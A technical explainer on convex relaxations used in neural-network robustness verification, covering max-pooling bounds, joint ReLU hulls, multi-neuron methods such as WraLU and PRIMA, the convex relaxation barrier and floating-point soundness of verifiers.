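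In the paper, B-Remove worked best and solved 88% of the problems that the older methods could not. It also gave nearly the same bounds as LayerSDP on problems that all the methods solved. Triangle-based verifiers need bounds on each ReLU's input to define the chord, and earlier semidefinite verifiers adopted these input bounds from them. The semidefinite relaxation needs bounds only on the network's input, because the ReLU equations then limit the size of the values in every later layer.

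## How are max pooling and other functions of several inputs bounded?

A max-pooling neuron usually takes the maximum over a 2×2 or 3×3 window of an image. Each input xᵢ has its own bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, so the inputs range over a box instead of an interval. As with ReLU, each piece gives a lower bound, so y ≥ xᵢ for every i. Together, these are the tightest lower bounds any convex relaxation can have.

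The upper bound is harder to construct. For a convex function of one input, it is the chord joining the two ends of the graph. With k inputs, the box has 2ᵏ corners, and usually no single plane passes through the graph at all of them.

### The corner test

An affine upper bound u on a convex function f is sound over a box exactly when u is at least f at every corner. To see why, write a point x of the box as a weighted average of the corners v₁, …, v_N, with nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to 1. Then

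f(x) ≤ λ₁f(v₁) + … + λ_N f(v_N) ≤ λ₁u(v₁) + … + λ_N u(v_N) = u(x).

The first step uses the convexity of f, the second uses the test, and the last holds because u is affine. Conversely, a bound that fails at a corner is unsound, since the corner is a permitted input. The proof works for any bounded region with flat sides.

For max pooling over k inputs, a plane u(x) is an upper bound on the maximum exactly when it is an upper bound on each input xᵢ. A verifier can therefore check the plane by confirming that the smallest value of u(x) − xᵢ over the input box is not negative for any i. To find that value, it sets each variable to its lower bound if its coefficient in u(x) − xᵢ is positive and to its upper bound if it is negative. This takes k short sums instead of an evaluation at each of the box's 2ᵏ corners, of which there are 16 for a 2×2 window and 512 for a 3×3 window.

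### Two inputs on the unit square

Let a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Their maximum is 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners. The planes y = a + b and y = 1 both pass the corner test, and together they form the upper side of the convex hull:

y ≥ a, y ≥ b, y ≤ a + b, y ≤ 1.

No convex relaxation can be tighter, because every point of the surface y = min(a + b, 1) is a weighted average of points on the graph of the maximum. The diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1) cuts the square into two triangles. The plane y = a + b equals the maximum at all three corners of the triangle that contains (0, 0), and the plane y = 1 equals it at all three corners of the other triangle. The convex hull of the graph is a tetrahedron with volume 1/6.

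Writing the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b), as before, gives the upper bound y ≤ (a + b + 1)/2, which allows y = 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true maximum is 1. The relaxed region has volume 1/3, twice that of the convex hull.

Rewriting a convex function of one input with ReLUs loses no precision, because the pre-activation of each ReLU determines x. Rewriting max(a, b) does lose precision, because the triangle relaxation uses only the interval for a − b, and different points in the square can have the same difference. For example, a − b is 0 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), so the triangle adds the same slack at both. The chord's value at 0 is the average of the ReLU's outputs at −1 and 1. Those pre-activations occur only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), and the resulting bound of 1 there agrees with the hull. At (1, 1), the slack makes the bound looser than the hull, because no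 mixture of other points in the square gives (1, 1).

Nesting makes the loss worse. If we compute the maximum of four inputs between 0 and 1 as max(max(a, b), max(c, d)) and rewrite each step this way, the triangles allow an output of 2.25.

### Linear bounds made for max pooling

Verifiers based on bound propagation need a single upper plane, so they must choose one face of the convex hull or use a looser bound. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) says that there was no agreed standard relaxation for the maximum. If one input's lower bound is above all the other inputs' upper bounds, that input is always the largest, and y = xᵢ is exact.

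For the remaining cases, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a bound called MaxLin. Let i be the input with the highest upper bound and j the input with the second highest. MaxLin uses

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The right-hand side rises from uⱼ at xᵢ = lᵢ to uᵢ at xᵢ = uᵢ. It is never below uⱼ, so it is at least as large as every input other than xᵢ. It is also at least xᵢ, because it starts at uⱼ, which is at least lᵢ in these cases, and ends at uᵢ. The lower bound is y ≥ xₘ, where xₘ is the input whose interval has the highest midpoint.

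Ti-Lin, an earlier method from the same group, allows the plane to slope in two inputs. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, chose this plane to minimise the volume between the upper and lower planes. On the unit square, Ti-Lin gives y ≤ a + b and MaxLin gives y ≤ 1, so each method uses a different one of the hull's two upper faces.

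The two methods can't be ranked by volume. A plane's average height over a box is its height at the centre, and outside the easy case both methods' planes have height (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2 there. No sound plane can be lower at that point, because the centre is the midpoint of two opposite corners, and the maximum is uᵢ at one and uⱼ at the other. For two inputs, even the plane from the ReLU rewriting has this height.

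Xiao and colleagues attribute MaxLin's advantage to a theorem that its upper bound minimises the volume for a ReLU layer and the max pooling that follows it, taken together. The published proof is faulty because it halves an affine expression as if it had no constant term. MaxLin's upper bound does minimise this volume, but so does Ti-Lin's. The ReLU chord maps the midpoint of each pre-activation interval to the midpoint of the output interval, so the comparison again depends only on the height at the centre. A likelier explanation for MaxLin's advantage is that its plane never exceeds uᵢ, the true maximum, whereas Ti-Lin's reaches 2 at (1, 1).

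On some networks, MaxLin substantially increased the average certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier could prove robustness. The table shows the increases.

| Compared with | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | +36% | +111% |
| DeepPoly | +14% | +62% |
| Ti-Lin | +2% | +49% |
| 3DCertify | −1% | +40% |

The other settings were the same for each comparison, so the differences come from the max-pooling bounds. Most of the averages are over only ten images. MaxLin took about as long as the other tools except 3DCertify, which searches for a good plane and took up to five times as long. The fivefold difference was on the one network where 3DCertify certified a slightly larger radius than MaxLin.

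*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-Based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the tests of Ti-Lin and reports improvements of up to 78.6% in certified accuracy, the share of inputs proved robust. *CAPM* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) bounds max pooling through a dual network and reports verifying 98% of inputs in a favourable case, against 73% for DeepPoly.

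### Including the affine map in the graph

An ordinary ReLU neuron loses precision for the same reason as the rewritten maximum. Anderson and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square. The pre-activation runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the chord is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4. At (1, 0) it allows 0.25, although the neuron returns 0. If we take the hull of the graph over x₁ and x₂ instead of over the pre-activation, two constraints replace the chord:

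y ≤ x₁/2 and y ≤ x₂/2.

The chord is the average of these two, so it is never tighter. The difference can grow with the number of inputs. For a ReLU applied to the sum of n inputs between −γ and γ, with n even, the chord allows γn/2 at the corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, while the hull allows only the true value, 0.

Joint hulls also tighten the bound on y₁ + y₂ in the earlier example, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The hull of the first neuron includes the constraint y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1, and the hull of the second includes y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. The triangles gave 3, and the semidefinite relaxation gave about 2.41. The new bound proves that the second-layer neuron ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 2.5) is always 0, which the triangle bound could not.

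Anderson and colleagues derive such hulls for the maximum of any d affine functions of the same inputs. Their general construction requires the inputs to lie in a bounded region with flat sides, and they give an explicit list of constraints when the region is a box. They add a weight zₖ ≥ 0 for each of the d functions, with the weights adding up to 1. In an exact solver, zₖ = 1 means that function k is the largest. For max pooling, their constraints simplify to y ≥ xᵢ for every i and

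y ≤ min(x₁ − l₁(1 − z₁), u₁z₁) + … + min(x_d − l_d(1 − z_d), u_d z_d).

Choosing one of the two expressions in each bracket gives 2ᵈ linear constraints, but a solver doesn't have to include them all. It can solve the problem with a few of them, pick the smaller expression in each bracket at the solution it found, and add the constraint these choices give if the solution violates it. Finding a violated constraint this way is called separation.

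On the unit square, the formula becomes y ≤ min(a, z₁) + min(b, z₂), which is equivalent to four constraints: y ≤ a + b, y ≤ 1, y ≤ a + z₂ and y ≤ b + z₁. A standard encoding of the maximum uses only the last two, which average to the same loose bound as before, y ≤ (a + b + 1)/2. Adding the first two constraints recovers the convex hull.

### ReLU with exponentially many constraints

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the joint hull of a ReLU and its affine map without the extra weights, so bound propagation can use it. The proof requires a box with finite bounds. The formula is simpler after rescaling the inputs to run from 0 to 1 and flipping any input with a negative weight, so that the neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) with positive weights.

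For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are 0 and all others are 1. For an unstable neuron, the upper side of the hull consists of one constraint for each set I and input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes ℓ negative:

y ≤ Σ wᵢxᵢ + ℓ(I)xₕ, where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

The corner test shows that each constraint is sound. If xₕ = 1, the right-hand side is at least 0. It is also at least the pre-activation, because setting every input outside I to 1 cannot lower the pre-activation. If xₕ = 0, the pre-activation is at most the sum over I plus ℓ(I ∪ {h}). Since ℓ(I ∪ {h}) is negative, the sum alone is large enough.

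With n nonzero weights, the number of constraints is at least n and can be as high as ⌈n/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ of n inputs. That maximum is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Still, the tightest constraint at a given point x is easy to find. We sort the inputs from smallest to largest and add them to I in that order, stopping before the first input that would make ℓ negative. That input is h. At (1, 0) in the example above, x₂ comes first and would make ℓ negative, so the constraint is y ≤ x₂/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the tightest constraint in time linear in n, without a full sort.

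The paper introduces two verifiers based on this result. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's linear bounds and replaces a neuron's upper bound with a joint constraint that the current solution violates. OptC2V adds violated joint constraints to a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample.

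| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangles, linear program | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6×100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| Digits, 9×200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the full triangle program on six of the seven networks tested. On the 9×200 network it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the triangle program. One well-chosen joint constraint per neuron can therefore be more effective than the complete triangle. FastC2V is also not subject to the limit that Salman and colleagues described for single-neuron methods, which applies to relaxations that link only the pre-activation and the output.

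### Activations that are not convex

The corner test can fail when the function isn't convex. For example, consider a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a hard sigmoid that clips x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1. The plane y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 equals the neuron's output at all four corners, but it isn't an upper bound, because at (1, 0.5) the neuron outputs 1 and the plane is at 0.75.

As with one input, the fix is to also check the breakpoints, at every point where they cross an edge of the box. The breakpoints are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which add four points to check, including (1, 0.5).

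Anderson and colleagues give sound joint constraints for clipped ReLU, which they say carry over to hard tanh, but they don't prove that these constraints describe the whole hull. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette go further for functions they call staircase functions, in which every piece has either slope 0 or one common slope. Hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step qualify, but leaky ReLU with γ > 0 and the absolute value don't. Separation, which means finding the best constraint, is a linear program. The common slope makes it fast because, after rescaling, the corner solutions contain only −1, 0 and 1, which narrows the search. For n inputs and k pieces, the running time grows as n log n + max(k, n).

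As before, the conditions are a bounded box and the graph's closure at jumps. The staircase method serves as a building block for other piecewise-linear activations.

Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, assume that the activation is continuous and that, on every interval, the upper side of its hull follows a chord from the left end to some "tie point" and then the function itself. Convex functions satisfy this, with the tie point at the right end. So do S-shaped functions, which are convex up to some input and concave after it. The activation need not be smooth, so hard tanh qualifies, and its tie point on [−2, 3] is 1.

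Their formula gives the height of the joint hull's upper side at a point x of a box, with inputs and weights rescaled as above:

1. If the pre-activation at x has reached the tie point, the height is the neuron's own output.
2. Otherwise, stretch x away from the origin until its largest coordinate is 1. If the pre-activation there has reached the tie point, the height at x is that of the one-dimensional chord.
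3. If it hasn't, the stretched point lies on a face of the box with one input fixed at 1. Find the height there by the same rules, then interpolate in a straight line back to the neuron's output at the origin.

Each round removes one input, so the method needs at most n one-dimensional hulls. For the clipped neuron above, the upper side is the smallest of 1, 2(x₁ + x₂)/3, x₁ + x₂/2 and x₂ + x₁/2. At (1, 0) it gives 0.5, the exact output, whereas the one-dimensional hull allows values up to 2/3. For an S-shaped function, turning the graph upside down and reversing the inputs gives the lower side.

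Carrasco and Muñoz say they know of no earlier work that goes beyond convex activations, but the staircase results already covered some non-convex ones. The table shows which functions meet the conditions of each exact result for a box.

| Function | Anderson and colleagues | Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, staircases | Carrasco and Muñoz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaky ReLU with 0 < γ < 1, absolute value | yes | no | yes |
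| Hard tanh, hard sigmoid | no | yes | yes |
| Unit step | no | yes | no |
| Max pooling | yes | no | no |

A box can still describe a neuron's inputs poorly. In the two-ReLU example, y₁ and y₂ each range from 0 to 2, so their box includes (2, 2), although their sum never exceeds 2. If the next layer computes ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1), the joint hull over the box allows an output of 1.5 at y₁ = y₂ = 1, where the neuron returns 1. The ordinary triangle gives a tighter bound there if the verifier has already proved that y₁ + y₂ is at most 2, because the pre-activation then lies between −1 and 1 and the chord limits the output to 1, the true maximum. Both relaxations are sound, so a verifier can impose their constraints together.

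## What is gained by relaxing several neurons together?

Most relaxations link each ReLU's output only to its own pre-activation. In the earlier network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the triangles therefore allowed y₁ + y₂ to reach 3, although its true maximum is 2. The sum reaches 3 at z₁ = z₂ = 1 and y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, and no choice of lines can exclude this point because (1, 1.5) lies in the convex hull of each ReLU's graph. The joint hulls of the previous section excluded it by linking each output to the neuron's inputs, but a verifier can also link the neurons to each other.

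### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues measured how much precision single-neuron relaxations lose on real classifiers. They computed the best bounds that any single-neuron relaxation can give. For ReLU networks, this means solving linear programs that include the triangle relaxation of every ReLU. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

They compared the results with the faster triangle-based bounds from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples*, an exact mixed-integer solver, and projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for a mislabelled input by following the network's gradient. The networks classified handwritten digits or small photographs, and some had been trained for robustness.

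One comparison used the largest ε for which an image keeps its label. A verifier gives a lower bound on this number, and an attack gives an upper bound. The optimal relaxation raised the lower bound only slightly, and the attack's upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times larger. The other comparison used the share of test images that some permitted change can make the network mislabel. The optimal relaxation again closed little of the gap, even when the gap was measured against the true share from an exact solver, so weak attacks can't fully explain it.

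Verifiers that optimise Lagrangian multipliers are subject to the same limit, even when they start from the exact activation function instead of a relaxation. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the best single-neuron bound for ReLU, the unit step, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows, and they call this common limit a convex relaxation barrier.

### Two ReLUs in one hull

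The first method to relax several neurons jointly was k-ReLU (2019). As Mao and colleagues describe it, k-ReLU jointly constrains the pre-activations and outputs of up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer. For two neurons, the relaxation is a four-dimensional region whose coordinates are the pre-activations z₁ and z₂ and the outputs y₁ and y₂.

Grouping helps only if the verifier has constraints that relate the pre-activations. Suppose its only constraints are that z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Then any point on the first ReLU's graph can occur with any point on the second's, so the joint graph is the product of the two graphs. The convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls, so the joint relaxation is the product of the same two triangles as before.

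In the example, z₁ and z₂ are related. Their sum is 2x₁ and their difference is 2x₂, so both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2. The pairs (z₁, z₂) therefore fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two axes cut the diamond into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each one. The joint hull is the convex hull of the points above the triangles' corners:

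| z₁ | z₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on the hull is largest at one of these points, so the sum of the outputs is at most 2, the true maximum.

*PRIMA* (2021) also splits the inputs into regions and bounds the function on each. For max pooling, each input xᵢ that can be the largest has its own region, where y = xᵢ. For sigmoid and tanh, it cuts the interval at a point c and bounds the curve on each side. As with the hull of the end points, containment doesn't require a convex activation function, because the regions cover all the inputs.

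Both methods leave stable neurons out of the groups because those neurons can be encoded exactly. Mao and colleagues show that leaving them out can lose information. The earlier network for the maximum of two inputs, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation for every k and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square. If the relaxation also includes the stable neuron that carries x₂, it gives the exact maximum, 1. The same relaxation is exact for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, if the network compares them one after another.

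The computation needed for the hull limits how many neurons can be relaxed together. In one set of tests, the exact joint hull of four ReLUs took about ten minutes to compute and had 38,000 constraints on average, and a network can contain thousands of such groups.

### Wrapping the ReLU hull

WraLU, the method in *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024), builds a slightly larger region around the exact hull, one output at a time, without computing the hull itself. The paper's worked example uses the diamond from above, cut off at z₂ = 1.2. Its corners are (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2), (2, 0) and (0, −2).

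The method begins with y₁ = ReLU(z₁). Over the cut diamond, the graph of y₁ is a sheet folded along the line z₁ = 0. Its two halves are the lower faces of the hull, which give the constraints y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ z₁.

For an upper face, WraLU takes an outer edge of the sheet and looks for a plane through that edge and one more corner. One edge runs from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), where z₁ + z₂ = −2 and y₁ = 0. Every non-vertical plane through it has the form

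2 + z₁ + z₂ = βy₁.

The corner (0.8, 1.2), where y₁ = 0.8, gives β = 5. This plane limits y₁ to 0.8 at (2, 0), where the ReLU returns 2, so WraLU rejects it. The corner (2, 0) gives β = 2, and all the other corners lie on the permitted side of that plane. In general, the smallest β is the safe one. Repeating this for the other edges leaves two upper constraints on y₁:

y₁ ≤ (2 + z₁ + z₂)/2 and y₁ ≤ (2 + z₁ − z₂)/2.

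The average of these constraints is the chord of the ordinary triangle relaxation, y₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2, so together they are at least as tight as the chord. At z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1.2, the chord allows y₁ to be up to 1, while the second constraint allows only up to 0.4.

WraLU then adds y₂ = ReLU(z₂) by the same procedure, starting from the constraints it has just found. The first becomes 2 + z₁ + z₂ − 2y₁ ≥ βy₂. At both corners where y₂ is positive, the left side is 2.4 and y₂ is 1.2, so β = 2. The result is

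y₁ + y₂ ≤ (2 + z₁ + z₂)/2.

This constraint also holds on the full diamond. In the two-ReLU network, z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, so the constraint becomes y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. Adding the two chords gave the weaker upper bound x₁ + 2.

### Where the proof needs ReLU to be convex

The lower faces need convexity for the same reason as in the triangle's proof.

The upper constraints wouldn't need it if WraLU checked every corner of every linear piece, as the end-point method does with one input. But some of these corners lie on the fold, such as the one at (0, 1.2), and finding them takes extra computation, so WraLU checks only the corners of the input region.

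This shortcut does depend on ReLU being convex. Every upper constraint that WraLU builds has an affine function of the pre-activations on one side. On the other side is a sum of terms yᵢ and yᵢ − zᵢ, multiplied by coefficients that are never negative. Both terms are convex functions of zᵢ, since yᵢ − zᵢ equals ReLU(−zᵢ). Their weighted sum is therefore convex, and the corner test from the previous section applies. (The proof printed in the paper contains a slip, since it says that a certain ReLU output is at most 0 where it should be at least 0. The corner test gives the same conclusion without that step.)

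The restriction to nonnegative coefficients makes the shortcut safe, but it also means that WraLU can miss parts of the hull. Ma and colleagues give the example of a triangular input region with z₁ ≥ −1, z₂ ≥ −1 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. The exact hull includes the constraint

3y₂ − y₁ ≤ 2 − z₁ + 2z₂,

which has a negative coefficient on y₁. WraLU can't produce it, and in this case it returns only the two ordinary triangles and the input region. At z₁ = z₂ = 1, it allows y₁ = 1 together with y₂ = 1.5, while the exact hull limits y₂ to 4/3 when y₁ is 1.

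### How close the wrapping comes

Ma and colleagues tested WraLU on groups of two to four ReLUs with random input regions. The table gives the average volume of each relaxation, divided by the volume of the exact hull, for the simpler of their two sets of regions. The last column combines the results of processing the outputs in two orders. The figures for four ReLUs are rough because the paper gives the exact hull's volume to only one significant digit.

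| ReLUs | Triangles | PRIMA's method | WraLU | WraLU, two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 76 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |

Small differences in width become large differences in volume when there are many dimensions. A group of four ReLUs has eight variables, so a region with 76 times the volume of the hull may be only about 1.7 times wider in each direction.

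The comparison also puts PRIMA's method at a disadvantage. The method accepts only octahedra, which are regions defined by limits on the pre-activations and on their sums and differences, like the diamond above. Most of the random regions had other shapes and had to be enlarged to octahedra first. Some of the extra volume comes from this enlargement and would not arise in PRIMA's normal use.

The gain in speed is clearer. For four ReLUs, WraLU took less than a millisecond, compared with 21 milliseconds for PRIMA's method and ten minutes for computing the exact hull. It also produced fewer constraints than PRIMA's method (80 against 282). For two ReLUs, however, WraLU was slightly slower than PRIMA's method and produced more constraints (16 against 12).

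Ma and colleagues built WraLU, which computes tighter hulls, into the PRIMA verifier. The verifier then proved robustness for about as many images as before, in as little as half the time.

### Other activation functions

*WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the wrapping method to sigmoid, tanh, max pooling, leaky ReLU and other functions. When building its constraints, the method replaces the activation function with a function that has two linear pieces, which it can handle in much the same way as ReLU.

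Substituting a two-piece function g for the activation function f gives valid upper bounds only if g ≥ f on the whole interval, and valid lower bounds only if g ≤ f there.

Hard tanh with limits −1 and 1 illustrates the condition. It never exceeds g(z) = max(−1, z), which is convex and has two pieces. Suppose two hard tanh neurons have pre-activations in the diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). At the corners, g(z₁) + g(z₂) is 2 on the right and at the top, and −1 on the left and at the bottom. A plane through these four values gives

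y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.75(z₁ + z₂).

The plane passes the corner test, so it is an upper bound on g(z₁) + g(z₂), and therefore on the sum of the two hard tanh outputs. At z₁ = z₂ = −1, the plane gives an upper bound of −1 on this sum, while the single-neuron hulls give −2/3. The true sum is −2.

Suppose instead that g stays at −1 up to z = −1 and then rises linearly to 1 at z = 2. It agrees with hard tanh at both ends of the interval and at the breakpoint z = −1, but at z = 1 it is only 1/3, while hard tanh is 1. The same construction gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ −1/3 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. At z₁ = z₂ = 1 this bound is 2/3, but the neurons' outputs add up to 2. For piecewise-linear functions, the breakpoint test rules out such errors if it covers the breakpoints of both f and g.

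Max pooling is already convex, but it usually has more than two pieces. A two-piece function can still bound it from above. For example, if a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, then max(a, b + c) is at least max(a, b, c).

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (2025) introduces WraAct and reports that it builds relaxations 400 times faster than PRIMA's method on average. The relaxations are also 150 times more precise by the article's own measure and have half as many constraints. These averages cover functions such as sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, and the speedup is for building the relaxation, not for verifying a network.

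The effect on verification is smaller but still substantial. On a benchmark of 100 samples, single-neuron methods verified fewer than 10, while WraAct verified more than 40. WraAct also verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. These gains are stronger evidence for joint relaxation than the WraLU results, where the number of proofs hardly changed. For image classifiers with about 22,000 neurons, WraAct took less than a minute per sample.

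Li and Hao (2025), in *Support Triangle Machine*, start from an existing single-neuron relaxation and "lift" it to several neurons. Like WraLU, their method handles the outputs one at a time. For each output, it breaks the single-neuron relaxation into linear parts, lifts each part with a geometric construction based on a triangle, and combines the results into a region used as the input for the next output. In the cut diamond, for example, lifting the chord y₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 would mean replacing it with tighter constraints that also involve z₂, such as the two that WraLU found.

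Lifting a single-neuron relaxation to a joint one could save a lot of work for new activation functions, because single-neuron relaxations are much easier to design. Li and Hao prove that the lifting is correct and report better precision in their experiments.

### A barrier for every fixed relaxation

Mao and colleagues prove that grouping more neurons can't make a convex relaxation complete, even if the verifier computes the exact joint hull of all the neurons in a layer.

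Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using four more ReLUs. If both u₁ and u₂ are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is 0. Either way, the network's output is at least 1.

The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Every convex relaxation of the first layer must therefore allow their midpoint, u = (1, 1). The network never produces this pair, but the later layers would turn it into an output of 0. A layerwise relaxation only adds constraints between neighbouring layers, so its constraints on the later layers cannot remove the point. The verifier's lower bound is therefore 0 instead of 1. If we multiply the output weights by 1,000, the error grows to 1,000.

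This differs from the barrier that Salman and colleagues found. Here the joint hull is already exact for its layer, and the error arises because the region that the verifier passes on is convex. In the two-ReLU network, the triangles were loose because they came from relaxing each neuron separately, and the joint hull fixed that.

Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the limit either. A joint hull over r consecutive layers can capture how u₁ and u₂ affect the output, but we can insert layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged. (ReLU leaves any nonnegative number unchanged.) With enough of these layers, no block of r layers includes both the layers that create the gap and the later layers where it loosens the bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that the limit remains even if r grows with the depth of the network, as long as r stays below some fixed fraction of the depth, such as 99%.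 If the block covers the whole network, the hull gives exact bounds, but computing it means solving the original problem.

Mao and colleagues extend the result from ReLU to all non-polynomial activation functions, including hard tanh and leaky ReLU.

Splitting the inputs avoids the barrier. If we split the example's inputs by which of the first two ReLUs are active, the pair (u₁, u₂) fills a triangle, a line segment or a single point on each part. These are all convex, so the relaxation adds no false pairs and the layerwise bounds are exact. In general, a verifier that relaxes whole layers never needs more parts than there are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and sometimes it needs far fewer. A single-neuron verifier sometimes needs fewer parts too, because a lone ReLU has two states but the triangle gives its exact range without splitting. Mao and colleagues also claim that a single-neuron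 verifier always needs at least one part per combination, which is therefore too strong.

### Why rewriting the network can help

The barrier seems to contradict the earlier theorem of Mao and colleagues that, for any fixed input region, every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by a ReLU network with exact layerwise bounds.

The clipping step from that discussion also works on the new example, whose output v always lies between 1 and 2:

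1 + ReLU(v − 1) − ReLU(v − 2).

The new network computes the same function. The relaxation still allows the false pair u = (1, 1), which gives v = 0. But the new layer maps 0 to 1, so the lower bound is now 1, which is exact.

The paper's proof outline emphasizes extra neurons that copy the network's inputs through to the last layer. Copies alone wouldn't help in this example, because the false pair (1, 1) would come with the copied input (−1, 0), the midpoint of the two real inputs, and the relaxation would still allow it. The later layers have to apply an operation that changes the bound, such as clipping.

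The two theorems are compatible because they fix different things before choosing the network. For the barrier, we fix the relaxation and then look for a network on which its bounds are loose. The rewriting result starts with a fixed function and input region, and we then look for a network that computes the function and on which the relaxation gives tight bounds. The original example and its clipped version compute the same function, but the verifier's bounds depend on the layers, so it gets a lower bound of 0 for the original and 1 for the clipped version.

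A complete verifier would need exact bounds for any network, and clipping can't provide them unless the true minimum and maximum are already known.

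## What can make a proved relaxation unsound in software?

The proofs so far use exact real numbers, but computers store numbers to limited precision. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit one about sixteen. When a verifier rounds the slope or intercept of a bound, the line can end up on the wrong side of part of the graph.

### A rounded chord

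Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a ReLU neuron has bounds l = −2 and u = 4. The exact chord is y = (2/3)x + 4/3, which rounds to y = 0.667x + 1.33. This line is too low at both ends:

| x | ReLU(x) | Rounded chord |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.998 |

The rounded chord and y ≥ x together limit x to at most about 3.994. A verifier would therefore report a false proof that the neuron never outputs more than 3.995, although the input 4 gives an output of 4.

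Rounding up both the slope and the intercept of the ReLU's linear upper bound can make the bound unsound, because a larger slope lowers the line wherever x is negative. With l = −8 and u = 4, the slope 1/3 and the intercept 8/3 round up to 0.334 and 2.67. At x = −8, the line is then at −0.002, below the ReLU's output of 0.

The slope-and-shift rule avoids this problem. The verifier can round the slope in either direction, as long as it then computes the intercept for the rounded slope. In the first example, ReLU(x) − 0.667x equals 1.334, 0 and 1.332 at −2, 0 and 4. Rounding the largest value, 1.334, up to 1.34 gives the sound upper bound y ≤ 0.667x + 1.34. The line lies 0.006 above the graph at x = −2 and 0.008 above at x = 4. For a lower line, the verifier rounds the smallest value down.

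This is called outward rounding. It has to cover every step of the calculation, including the pre-activation bounds, where l is rounded down and u is rounded up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third at VNN-COMP in 2026, claim without restriction in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, they limit the claim to CPUs, although PyRAT can also run on GPUs.

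### The network rounds too

Outward rounding guarantees bounds on the network's exact output, but the network in use also rounds its results. In three-digit arithmetic, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A verifier that calculates with more digits could correctly bound the exact sum, 100.8, between 100.7 and 100.9, and both rounded results would fall outside those bounds.

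Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call these two guarantees theoretical and practical soundness. They prove that the first does not imply the second for interval analysis and its variants. Every verifier they tested failed on networks they built to expose the difference. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already demonstrated floating-point failures in two verifiers.

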